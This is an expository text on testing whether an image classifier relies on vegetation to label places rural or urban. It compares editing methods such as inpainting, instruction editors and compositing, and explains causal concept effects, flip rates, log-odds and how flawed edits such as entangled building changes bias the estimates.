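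Changing even one word of the caption can produce a very different picture, so Prabhu and colleagues needed two ways to preserve the original. The first is a form of inversion. They run the denoising steps backwards from the photograph's grid to find noise that should lead back to it. This alone is not accurate enough, because the model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the caption and once with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference to make the picture fit the caption better. The exaggeration makes the copy differ from the photograph, so they adjust the numbers that represent the empty caption at each step until the denoising steps lead back to the photograph.

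They also reuse the original picture's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to one another and to the words of the caption. Reusing the maps for many steps keeps the layout but makes large changes difficult, so changing the background or weather requires reusing them for fewer steps. GANs involve much the same choice between a faithful copy and an editable one. Prabhu and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to the number of steps, so they tune it automatically by measuring whether the image changed in the way the caption did. If the office did the same, some photographs would keep their layout more strictly than others, and their scores would be harder to compare.

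Instruction-based editors need neither a mask nor a caption of the original. The user supplies the photograph and an instruction such as "remove the trees along the road" or "plant trees between the parking bays". *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026) credits InstructPix2Pix (2023) with the shift to this approach. Its developers trained one model on synthetic pairs of images with matching instructions, and it could make many kinds of edit without separate optimisation for each photograph. This method is the most convenient, but the user can't directly control which parts of the photograph change.

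### Why removing trees is harder than adding them

To add a tree to an empty verge, the model has to produce a plausible tree and its shadow. The original photograph shows everything the tree will cover, and the office can always go back to it. To remove a tree, the model has to produce whatever stood behind it, which the photograph doesn't show. That could be a garden wall, a shop or an open field. Any of these would make a believable street, but each could give a different rural score.

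Suppose the office masks the row of trees in its photo and runs the same model three times with different noise. The three versions show a brick house (rural score 0.41), a hedge (0.58) and a gap with a view of hills (0.66). The trees are gone from all three, so the differences between the scores must come from what replaced them, which the office could not have seen from a single edit. Which version the office should use depends on what it wants to know about the trees.

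Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *PICABench* that removing an object should also remove its shadow and reflections. If the mask covers only the trees, their shadows remain on the road and may lead the model to paint new trees. Extending the mask to the shadows means the model has to generate more of the road.

Clouds in satellite images pose a similar problem, and there researchers can check the answer. Sanguigni and colleagues took cloud-free images, hid parts of them behind cloud-shaped masks and had a diffusion model fill the gaps. The results had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 24.6 decibels against the true images, a typical error of about 6% of the full brightness range. The images were only 64 pixels on each side, so the figure can't be applied to street photographs. But the office could use the same method to mask tree-shaped areas in photographs where the houses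 are in plain view and see how often the model paints something that changes the rural score.

Vegetation is easier to remove when the surroundings leave little doubt about what it covers. For example, a small tree in the middle of a car park almost certainly covers more of the car park.

### What editors leave alone

Diffusion models overtook GANs for image editing. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes the later rise of autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, and of hybrids that combine them with diffusion. By October 2026, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had compared 58 editing systems. The closed systems included OpenAI's GPT-Image series and Google's Nano Banana series. The open ones, which researchers can run themselves, included Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.2 Dev, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL.

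Most benchmarks concentrate on whether an editor does what the user asked. The office needs to know as well how much changes elsewhere. Pu and colleagues measured this by excluding the edited area and computing the PSNR over the rest:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R²/MSE)

where R is the full brightness range and MSE is the mean squared error. Higher is better. A PSNR of 34 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 2% of the range, and 17 decibels to about 14%. They also had a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, check whether the edits were physically plausible. The table gives some of their results. The columns on shadow edits come from a category that tests how light travels and casts shadows.

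| Editor | PSNR outside the edit, shadow edits | PSNR outside the edit, all edits | Physical checks passed, shadow edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 34.1 | 28.4 | 47% |
| Step1X-Edit | 30.4 | 24.7 | 45% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 27.6 | 24.6 | 55% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 27.4 | 23.0 | 61% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 63% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 19.9 | 19.4 | 63% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 16.8 | 15.5 | 61% |

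The figures for all edits include changes of season, weather and time of day, which are meant to alter the whole picture, so the shadow edits are a better guide to removing a tree from a photograph.

BAGEL's lead in PSNR is weak evidence that it edits well, because an editor that returned every photograph unchanged would have a perfect PSNR. BAGEL passed fewer than half of the physical checks. Pu and colleagues also retrained FLUX.1 Kontext on pairs of frames from real videos. Its PSNR on changes of season, weather and time of day rose from 12.5 to 40.2 decibels, while the share of checks it passed fell from 49% to 45%. The retrained model probably left many of those pictures almost unchanged.

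Longer instructions can also make the edited photograph less faithful to the original. When Pu and colleagues described the expected result in detail, BAGEL passed 66% of all checks instead of 45%, but its PSNR fell from 28.4 to 15.2 decibels. FLUX.1 Kontext also passed more checks, and its PSNR fell by only 3 decibels. An office that describes the treeless street in detail might therefore remove the trees more successfully but preserve less of the rest of the street.

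If an editor shifts the whole picture by one pixel, PSNR counts every sharp edge as an error, although a person would not notice the shift. In *EdiVal-Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead compare features that a neural network computes from the background and from each object that should have stayed the same. They tested editors on 572 real images with 1,716 instructions, including 205 to remove an object. GPT-Image-1 followed instructions very well but again ranked near the bottom for consistency, where GPT-Image-1.5 was clearly better. Because two quite different measures agree on this, it probably isn't an artefact of either.

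Chen and colleagues also found that brightness drifted when they made several edits in a row. Qwen-Image-Edit did well on the first edit and much worse on later ones. If the office wants versions of its street with one, two and three trees missing, it should make each from the original photograph. They also noticed that GPT-Image-1 tends to make pictures more attractive, which could be a problem for the test if the classifier's rural photographs were more attractive than its urban ones.

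Yang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes newer editors than those in the table. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst kept the rest of the picture most consistent, and the leading closed models generally did well at this. The scores came from a vision-language model, Gemini-3-Flash, which rated the images from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues warn that such models often miss small local changes, so a high rating is weaker evidence than a pixel comparison. Even the best system solved only 56.6% of the tasks, but this matters less to the office because many of the tasks require the editor to work out what to change, whereas "remove the trees" states the change directly.

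Restricting where an editor can act helps prevent unintended changes. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes a way to estimate the region that an instruction refers to and protect the rest of the image during denoising, which reduced such changes with Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit.

None of these benchmarks is specific to vegetation, and trees are hard to edit because sky and walls show through hundreds of small gaps. The office should therefore test on its own photographs how well an edit preserves everything outside the vegetation. PIE-Bench provides 700 edits, each with a mask of the region that should change. *Diffusion Image Editing via Asynchronous Token Decoding* (2026) uses these masks to compute PSNR and three other measures over the rest of the picture. The office could do the same and discard edits that change too much outside the mask.

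### Cutting and pasting

Compositing avoids the generator altogether. The office cuts a tree out of one photograph, using a mask that marks exactly which pixels belong to it, and pastes it into another. At each pixel, the new colour is

C = aF + (1 − a)B

where F is the colour of the tree, B is the colour of the street photograph, and a is the mask's value. The mask is 1 on the trunk and 0 away from the tree. At the edge of the crown, a pixel might have a = 0.3 and show 30% leaf and 70% sky.

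Pasting a tree into a photograph changes only the pixels inside the mask, and the researcher knows how much of the picture the leaves cover. A researcher can paste the same tree into 1,000 photographs, or enlarge it to fill 5%, 10% and then 20% of one. The method suits satellite images particularly well because they are taken from above at a known scale. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a crown six metres across should be 20 pixels wide.

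Pasting a tree into a photograph can look unrealistic. A tree photographed at noon looks wrong on an overcast street, and without a shadow it seems to float. A classifier might also react to the hard edges left by the pasting rather than to the tree. Removing a tree is worse, because something has to fill the hole. Plain grey leaves a tree-shaped patch unlike anything on a real street. A piece of neighbouring wall or sky may look better, and an older photograph taken from the same place before the trees were planted would be better still.

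Compositing also works well with generators. Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave their editing system ordinary drawing and copying tools as well as a generative editor, partly because generative models can alter regions unrelated to the request. The office could have an instruction-based editor remove the trees, then copy only the repainted area back into the original photograph. This works if the edited image is still aligned with the original. If the houses have moved by a few pixels, their walls won't line up at the edge of the mask.

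| Method | Control over the vegetation | Realism | Preservation of the rest | Labels or masks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion and a latent direction | Amount, in small steps, but not place | Good for ordinary codes and short steps | Limited by the reconstruction | Labels or a scoring program to find the direction |
| Masked inpainting | Place, and roughly the content | Usually good, but hidden background is a guess | Exact outside the mask if original pixels go back in | A mask for each photograph |
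| Changed caption | Content, but not exact place | Usually good | Depends on the inversion and the reused attention maps | A caption for each photograph |
| Instruction | Content, and place only in words | Often high, with errors in shadows and reflections | Varies widely between editors | None |
| Compositing | Exact place and size | Weak at edges and shadows, poor for removal | Exact outside the mask | Masks and a supply of cut-out trees |

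To remove the row of trees from its two-lane road, the office would probably do best to use masked inpainting, repeat it several times with different noise, and paste the original pixels back outside the mask each time. To add trees to a bare street or a car park, it could start with compositing, which takes little effort and makes clear exactly what changed, and then repeat some of the edits with inpainting. If the pasted trees raise the rural score and the inpainted ones do not, the office should check the pasted trees' edges and shadows before drawing any conclusion about vegetation.

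## How is the effect of vegetation on the decision measured?

The planning office can measure the effect of vegetation for a single street by taking the difference between the classifier's rural scores for two versions of the street, one with vegetation and one without. To measure the effect in general, the office has to average this difference over many streets. The average depends on which streets the office includes, what it puts in place of the trees and what else it lets change.

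Goyal and colleagues call this average the causal concept effect, or concept effect for short. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), it is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's score for it and E is the average over images. If C is vegetation and f(I) is the rural score, a concept effect of 0.18 means that switching vegetation on rather than off raises the rural score by 0.18 on average. An effect of zero can mean that the classifier ignores vegetation. It can also mean that vegetation raises the score in some scenes and lowers it in others, so the office should keep the individual differences as well as their average.

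### Observing vegetation and setting it

The "do" stands for an intervention. Without it, E[f(I) | C = 1] is the average score of the photographs that contain vegetation. E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] is the average score after someone has put vegetation into every scene, including the city squares that had none. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* describes this as the difference between observing and doing. Observing a relationship requires only enough data, whereas predicting the result of an action requires either an experiment or a model of what causes what. The office can run the experiment by editing its photographs.

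Goyal and colleagues assume that an image arises in two steps:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε₁)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε₂)

The function h sets the concepts for a scene, and g turns them into a picture. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ are random inputs that account for all remaining variation. Because h sets the concepts together, they can be correlated. For example, a scene with tower blocks will rarely include a wood. An intervention on C₀ replaces its value with 0 or 1, keeps the other concepts as h set them, and then runs g as before. According to *Causality, mediation and time*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the do-notation, called this surgery because it cuts the influences on one variable and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

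This assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which Goyal and colleagues acknowledge may fail when concepts exclude one another. For example, a satellite tile completely covered by forest can't also show a tower block, so an image generator can't add full forest cover and keep the tower block.

### Three ways to estimate the effect

The office can run its classifier on any picture, so it doesn't have to model the step from image to score. But it does need a way to carry out g, the step from concepts to image. Goyal and colleagues used three estimates.

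1. The exact estimate requires full control over how the images are made. The researcher produces each image twice, with only the concept different, and averages the differences between the scores.
2. The decoder-only estimate uses a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives a concept label and a class label along with the latent code. The researcher draws a random code, decodes it once with the concept label at 1 and once at 0, and subtracts the scores. Averaging over many codes gives the effect.
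3. The encoder-decoder estimate starts from a real image. The encoder infers a code, and the decoder generates one new image with the concept label flipped. The researcher then compares the classifier's score for the new image with its score for the original.

Only the encoder-decoder estimate can measure the effect for particular photographs, such as the ones the office's classifier got wrong. But it compares a real image with a generated one, so any reconstruction error affects the result.

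### Coloured bars, bathrooms and faces

To test these estimates, Goyal and colleagues needed images for which they knew the true effect, so they drew pictures of a single bar. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and treated colour as the concept. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its classification and the concept effect was 0. The TCAV score for colour was nevertheless 1.0, the highest possible, probably because colour and class were so strongly correlated.

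They then varied how often each colour appeared in each class. They did the same with photographs of bathrooms and showers, pasting in a cut-out object at a fixed size and position. The table gives the effect on the score for "horizontal" or "bathroom". The observed gap is the difference in average score, without any intervention, between images that have the concept and images that don't.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder | Observed gap |
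|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Bathrooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Bathrooms | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Bathrooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Bathrooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

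The observed gap is too large in every row. In the first row, it is almost exactly what a network that ignores colour would produce. If the two classes are the same size, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a network that always identifies the shape correctly gives a gap of 0.20.

The decoder-only estimate was within about 0.06 of the true effect in all eight rows. The encoder-decoder estimate was only about half the true effect in most of the strongly biased settings. In the fourth row it captured almost none of the effect, so an office relying on it there would have cleared a classifier that depended heavily on colour.

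The results for the bars also show that the bias in the training images does not reliably predict what a network uses. A 90/10 split gave no effect, but a 98/2 split gave an effect of 0.47. For the bathroom images, Goyal and colleagues chose the two scene types that were easiest to confuse, because networks did not use the pasted object when the classes were easy to tell apart. A classifier that separates city centres from open farmland may rely little on trees, while one that separates suburbs from small towns may rely on them more.

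On images of coloured digits, both generator-based estimates were within 0.005 of the true effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. The effect here is the average change in the probabilities of the ten digits, which can't exceed 0.2. No true effect was available for photographs of celebrities, where the concept was blonde hair and the classifier labelled people as women or men, so Goyal and colleagues used edits by another generator, StarGAN, as a stand-in. The encoder-decoder estimate agreed with the stand-in to within 0.01, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the stand-in also compared real photographs with generated ones.

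Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown, as it is for the office. Changing the class should move the score a lot, and switching a meaningless dummy concept on and off should hardly move it. On the digits, the first check gave 0.152 and the second gave 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both does not prove it right.

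The same subtraction now works with newer image editors than the conditional autoencoders used in 2019. In *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model lists the concepts in a photograph. A segmentation model masks each concept, and an inpainting model fills the mask. *OCCAM* measures the concept's contribution as the resulting drop in the predicted class's score.

### What takes the place of the vegetation

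As the three inpainted versions of the tree-lined street showed, the rural score depends on what replaces the vegetation. "Without vegetation" is therefore not a single state, and the office has to choose a replacement. Imagine a satellite tile of a green field beside a road, with a rural score of 0.85. The office makes three edited versions, with these invented results:

| What replaces the field | Rural score | Apparent effect of vegetation |
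|---|---|---|
| Bare soil | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Tarmac | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Houses | 0.15 | 0.70 |

All three edited versions remove the field's vegetation. The first shows how the classifier responds to the loss of greenery when the land stays open. The second also adds paving and the third adds buildings, so most of the 0.70 is probably not due to the loss of plants. The office can separate some of these effects by comparing the edited versions. For example, the score is 0.30 lower with tarmac than with soil, although neither version has any vegetation in the field.

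Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a treatment comes in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner, with or without supplements. The effect on the infant's weight can differ between these versions, so researchers need to define the treatment more precisely.

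For concepts with more than two values, Goyal and colleagues measure the effect against a stated base value. For their coloured digits, they used the image's own colour as the base and averaged the effect over the other colours. In the field example, such an average would be about 0.37. It would not describe any of the three edits, and it would change if the office added a fourth. To test reliance on vegetation in satellite tiles, bare soil is probably the best main comparison, with tarmac and houses reported separately. In a street photograph, the closest equivalent is whatever is actually behind the trees, if the office can find out.

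### Changing vegetation alone or letting its consequences follow

Felling a tree on a real street also removes its shadow and may lead residents to park on the verge. The office has to decide whether its edited photograph should include such consequences.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, calculated the effect both ways for classifiers of celebrity photographs. They combined the classifier with an image generator and a causal model of how some concepts affect others. In this model, makeup affects whether a nose looks pointy and eyebrows look arched. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding makeup alone would change the label with a probability of 0.353. The probability rose to 0.410 when the nose and eyebrows could also change as the causal model predicted.

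The smaller figure better measures whether the classifier responds to makeup itself, while the larger one better predicts what would happen if these women put makeup on. To test whether the classifier relies on trees, the office would need to change only the trees and their shadows. To predict whether the classifier would relabel this street if the city felled its trees, the office would also need to include the other effects of felling them.

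An edit that includes the consequences of changing vegetation should still leave alone anything that only correlates with vegetation. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, point out that age affects hair colour but not gender, so an edit that makes a woman older may turn her hair grey but should not turn her into a man. Similarly, construction often removes vegetation, but removing trees does not create buildings, so the buildings should stay the same under both of the office's questions.

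Getting the consequences of a change right is much harder than leaving them out. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and their labels alone can't determine how a picture would look if one concept were different, even when we also know which concepts affect which others. Bjøru and colleagues handle this partly by calculating a range. For makeup, the data and the assumed causal links are consistent with any probability from 0.401 to 0.442, and the single figure of 0.410 depends on further assumptions. They also used a language model to help choose the direction of the links. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a vision-language model infers the consequences of each change, such as a wet road, and adds them to the prompt for the edited image. This is convenient, but the office's test of its classifier would then depend on another model's predictions about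 streets.

### How often the change is enough to alter the label

The office files photographs by label, so it may care less about the average score than about how many labels depend on the trees. The flip rate is the share of all edited images whose predicted label changes. Bjøru and colleagues use a related measure from Pearl's work, the probability of sufficiency. For vegetation V and the label "rural", it is

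P(label would be rural under do(V = 1) | V = 0 and label is urban)

The formula gives the probability that adding vegetation would be enough to make the classifier answer "rural" for a photograph without vegetation that it now labels urban. The same formula works for removing vegetation from photographs labelled rural. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, call this second probability the probability of necessity, because it measures how often the label depended on the vegetation. They estimated both probabilities with GAN edits, but acknowledge that their method does not separate the effects of different attributes well.

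A fixed edit to a single photograph either changes the classifier's decision or does not. The effect becomes a probability when it is uncertain what else would change as a result of the edit. In one photograph from Bjøru and colleagues, the classifier still labelled a woman young after she was made to look older, but not when she was also given grey hair or glasses. Her probability of sufficiency was 0.121, which is the chance that ageing would bring grey hair, glasses or both.

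Sufficiency can differ sharply from a TCAV score. Among women whom the classifier labelled unattractive, the TCAV score for arched eyebrows was 0.995, but the probability that giving them arched eyebrows would change the label was only 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction may also reflect correlated concepts. TCAV scores also don't measure the size of each response, and small responses rarely change a label.

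### An invented example with five photographs

Suppose the office picks five photographs at random from those in its collection that contain vegetation, and removes the vegetation from each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Photograph | Rural score with vegetation | Rural score without | Difference | Label changes at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | No |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
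| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | No |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | No |

The mean difference is 0.90/5 = 0.18. This is the effect only among photographs that have vegetation. To measure the effect for the whole collection, the office would also have to add vegetation to the photographs without any.

Five photographs are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.164, so the standard error of their mean is 0.164/√5, or about 0.07. With 4 degrees of freedom, the t multiplier is 2.78. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.18 ± 0.20, or about −0.02 to 0.38, which includes zero. If the differences vary as much in a larger sample, the office would need about 115 photographs to reduce the margin of error to 0.03. The photographs should come from different streets, because two views of the same street tend to give similar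 differences and so add less information than views of two streets.

Two of the five photographs changed label, a flip rate of 40%. Photograph A's score fell by 0.30 and it kept its label, while C's fell by only 0.10 and its label changed. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would reduce the flip rate to zero without changing any scores. Two of the three photographs initially labelled rural changed, so the estimated probability that removing vegetation is sufficient to change a rural label to urban is about 0.67. With so few photographs, both shares are very imprecise.

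Now suppose the office had skipped the editing and compared averages instead. In the same invented collection, photographs with vegetation have an average rural score of 0.60 and photographs without it have an average of 0.10, an observed gap of 0.50. The gap has two parts:

observed gap = effect of vegetation in the green photographs + gap that would remain without their vegetation

If the effect is 0.18, vegetation leaves 0.32 of the 0.50 gap unexplained. If the plants were removed from the green photographs, the classifier would still rate those photographs as more rural than the bare ones, perhaps because they show lower houses and narrower roads. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.38, is below 0.50, so the five edits already give some reason to doubt that vegetation explains the whole gap.

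### Probabilities and log-odds

The change in B's score, 0.40, is larger than the change in A's, 0.30. But a probability near 1 has little room to move, which can hide a strong response. Many researchers therefore also report the change in log-odds, where the log-odds of a score p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. The log-odds fall by 1.79 in both photographs, from 2.20 to 0.41 in A and from 1.39 to −0.41 in B, so by this measure vegetation mattered equally in the two. A photograph whose score falls from 0.999 to 0.99 loses less than 0.01 in probability but 2.31 in log-odds, a larger drop in log-odds than in A or B.

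For a classifier with two labels, the log-odds are usually the raw score that the network converts into a probability. They are better for detecting whether the network responds to vegetation at all, while probabilities are better for judging whether the response matters to the office, since photographs at 0.99 and 0.999 are filed in the same place.

Russo and colleagues report both kinds of change. For confidence, they use the percentage drop in the score of the originally predicted class and count any rise as zero. The office should not count rises as zero when it averages, because removing vegetation from photograph D makes the classifier more confident in its original answer, "urban", which their formula would treat as no change.

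### From on and off to more and less

To see how the score depends on the amount of vegetation, the office can plot one against the other in a dose-response curve. An edit that removes all vegetation can't show this. Suppose the two-lane road scores 0.44 without trees, 0.72 with trees over 5% of the picture, 0.79 at 10%, 0.80 at 20% and 0.81 at 40%. Most of the rise comes with the first 5%, so this classifier would be responding mainly to whether there are trees, and much less to how much of the picture they cover.

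Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, drew such curves for computer-generated scenes of a coloured object in a room. They took a scene that their classifier had mislabelled and set one factor at a time to each of its possible values. For each value, they produced 100 counterfactual versions, letting any factors that depended on the changed one vary too, and plotted the average log-odds with a confidence band. Only the curve for floor colour crossed from the wrong label to the right one, so they concluded that floor colour had caused the mistake. Their dataset already contained every combination of factors, so they could look up each new picture instead of generating it. The office can't do this because it has no such collection of street images.

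Parafita and Vitrià also warn that parts of a curve may be meaningless. Brightness in their data ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, so the classifier had never seen anything outside that range. A similar problem arises with a street photograph that is 90% leaves.

The office should look at the curves for individual photographs before averaging them. If each photograph's score jumps at a different amount of vegetation, the average curve will rise smoothly, making the classifier's response look gradual when it is sudden for every photograph.

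How much of the picture is changed also matters when comparing concepts. In Russo and colleagues' example of macaws, removing the "parrot" lowered the score far more than removing the "beak" or "eye", as expected given that the parrot mask covers the whole bird. They record the share of the picture that each mask covers, and the office would need to do the same before saying that trees matter more than road signs.

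### Vegetation and buildings together

The effect of vegetation may depend on what else is in the picture. To find out, the office can make four versions of the same street, with and without trees and with either low houses or tower blocks. Invented scores might look like this:

| Buildings | No trees | Trees | Change in score | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low houses | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
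| Tower blocks | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.39 |

Two factors interact, in the statistical sense, when the effect of one depends on the other. Measured in probabilities, the interaction is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, and trees change the label only next to low houses. Measured in log-odds, there is no interaction, because the network adds the same amount for trees in both rows. Next to tower blocks, the probability is so close to zero that this addition barely changes it. If the effects in log-odds had also differed, the office would have evidence that the network combines trees and buildings in a more complicated way.

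Comparing subgroups is easier but less conclusive. Bjøru and colleagues found that giving people grey hair would change the classifier's answer from "young" to "old" with a probability of 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. The classifier may treat grey hair differently on men, or the men's photographs may already have been closer to the threshold. Parafita and Vitrià suggest changing two factors at once but report no results for it.

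## When does an edited image give the wrong answer about the classifier?

Flawed edits can give the office the wrong answer even when it calculates the concept effect correctly. If removing the trees also adds a building or leaves a smear where the trees stood, the difference between the scores includes the classifier's response to the building or smear. An edit can also change the score without visibly changing the vegetation, or produce a scene unlike anything in the training images. Some of these errors inflate the measured effect of vegetation, and some hide it.

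### Removing trees can add buildings

Because of entanglement, an edit that removes trees may also add buildings, as the satellite GAN's urbanisation direction did. In the invented example with five photographs, removing the vegetation lowered the average rural score from 0.53 to 0.35, an effect of 0.18. Suppose the edited photographs turn out to contain more buildings as well. The office makes another version of each photograph with the extra buildings and all the original vegetation, and the average rural score is 0.41. The buildings alone lowered the score by 0.12, so removing the vegetation seems to account for the remaining 0.06.

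| | Original buildings | Extra buildings |
|---|---|---|
| With vegetation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Without vegetation | Unknown | 0.35 |

The 0.06 is the effect of removing vegetation from streets that already have the extra buildings. It equals the effect on the original streets only if the effects of buildings and vegetation add, in which case the unknown score is 0.47. If the unknown score were 0.38, removing vegetation would have an effect of 0.15 on the original streets, and the buildings would matter much less once the vegetation was gone. The office can't tell which is true without an edit that removes only the vegetation.

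Entanglement inflates the measured effect when the unintended change moves the score in the same direction as the intended one, and hides it when the unintended change moves the score the other way. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues probably met the second case in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), where they used StyleGAN2 faces to test classifiers that label people as male or female. Longer hair made almost no difference to the error rate for men, but the edit that lengthened men's hair often added a beard too. They think the beards are a likely reason that hair length seemed to have so little effect.

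Parafita and Vitrià point out that training a generator for realism penalises any image that looks unrealistic, including unusual combinations that someone may want to test. So if a user asks for a moustache on a woman's face, the generator may fail to add it, or may start removing features that it associates with women. Similarly, a generator trained on few images of treeless villages could leave half the trees standing, which would make the effect of removing them look too small. It could also make the village look more like a town, which would probably make the effect look too large.

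### Measuring everything else that changed

The office can look for accompanying changes by measuring every concept it can think of before and after the edit. A segmentation model can do this with little effort by counting tree, building and road pixels. Removing trees that stood in front of a house will always increase the number of building pixels, so the office would also need to check whether the edited image has more buildings or taller ones.

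A segmentation model has learned associations of its own, and may be more likely to label a house as a tower block when no trees stand beside it. Balakrishnan and colleagues paid people to label their generated faces, because a classifier's biases would have affected the test. Five raters scored each face for seven attributes, including hair length, age and facial hair, and for how fake it looked. For 13,000 images this came to 520,000 ratings, which took about ten hours and, at 1.2 US cents each, would have cost about $6,200. The raters generally agreed well. The researchers treated the raters' answers, rather than the generator's settings, as the truth, and in one case the raters saw a man where the settings called for a woman.

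An edit can change something that neither the raters' questions nor the automatic labels cover. After collecting ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that turning dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which they had not asked about. Goldwasser and Hooker used automatic labels. One of their edits changed a classifier's answer about gender and visibly shortened the person's hair, but their list of changes omitted the hair because they had no label for its length. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), a later study that also used generated faces, collected more than 500,000 human annotations and warned that raters might base their judgements on something unforeseen, such as two faces having nearly the same hairstyle. The office should therefore show raters some of its image pairs and ask them what is different.

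### Matched series

Balakrishnan and colleagues also designed the images to reduce accompanying changes. They made eight matched images from each starting face, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They used the human ratings of 5,000 faces to find a latent direction for each attribute, made each direction orthogonal to the original directions for the other attributes, and moved the starting face's latent code along the corrected directions. Without the correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

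The thousand series contained 8,000 faces. The researchers discarded those that looked fake or that raters could not clearly place in one of the intended groups, leaving 5,713. A planning office could build a similar series from one street, with and without trees and with low or tall buildings, and check each version before using it.

Because some unwanted changes remained, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the classifiers' errors from all the rated attributes at once. For its pairs of photographs, the office could use a simpler version:

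Δsᵢ = βᵥΔvᵢ + β_bΔbᵢ + eᵢ

where Δsᵢ is the change in the score of photograph i, Δvᵢ and Δbᵢ are the measured changes in vegetation and buildings, and eᵢ is whatever remains. The coefficient βᵥ estimates the effect of vegetation with buildings held fixed. This requires the unwanted building change to vary from photograph to photograph. If every edit adds buildings in exact proportion to the trees it removes, the data fit any division of the effect between the two equally well.

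Balakrishnan and colleagues also require that a linear model fit reasonably well and that the regression include every relevant attribute except those the tested attribute influences. The office should therefore leave tree shadows out of the regression if it counts them as part of the trees.

Portraits and matched faces gave different results when used to test classifiers, which is evidence that matching matters. Earlier researchers had tested commercial systems on portraits of members of parliament and found the most errors for dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers of their own and found the same pattern on similar portraits. On the matched faces, however, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and gender all had significant effects. Hardly any light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so the differences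 attributed to skin colour could partly reflect hair length.

This shows that matching can overturn a conclusion, but the new conclusion may still be wrong, because nobody knew the true effects and the beards and earrings were still there. The researchers also ran only their own two classifiers on the matched faces, not the commercial systems.

### When the classifier reacts to the generator's texture

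Generated images often contain slight blur, repeated patterns or visible joins. If the office's rural photographs came from an older, blurrier camera, its classifier may have learned that blur means "rural". Every edit that adds blur would then raise the rural score, so the test would understate how much the score falls when trees are removed and overstate how much it rises when trees are added.

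The first remedy is to compare the edited image with the reconstruction instead of the original photograph. In the earlier example, this reduced the apparent effect of the trees from 0.37 to 0.26. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, built their whole comparison this way. Their encoder E turns a photograph x with attributes a into a code, and their generator G uses that code twice:

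reconstruction = G(E(x, a), a)

counterfactual = G(E(x, a), a′)

where a′ contains the changed attribute. Both images come from the same code and the same generator, so they share many of the same faults, and the comparison cancels the effect of those they share. It doesn't cancel a fault that only the edited image has, such as a join around the area where the trees stood. For masked inpainting, a better control is to mask the trees and ask the model to paint trees there again. Both versions then contain a repainted area of the same size.

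A bad reconstruction can spoil the comparison in another way. Goldwasser and Hooker show reconstructions that altered a person's profile, eyes or hair before any edit. If reconstructing a street image already removes half the trees, the edit can remove only the other half, and the measured effect will probably be too small.

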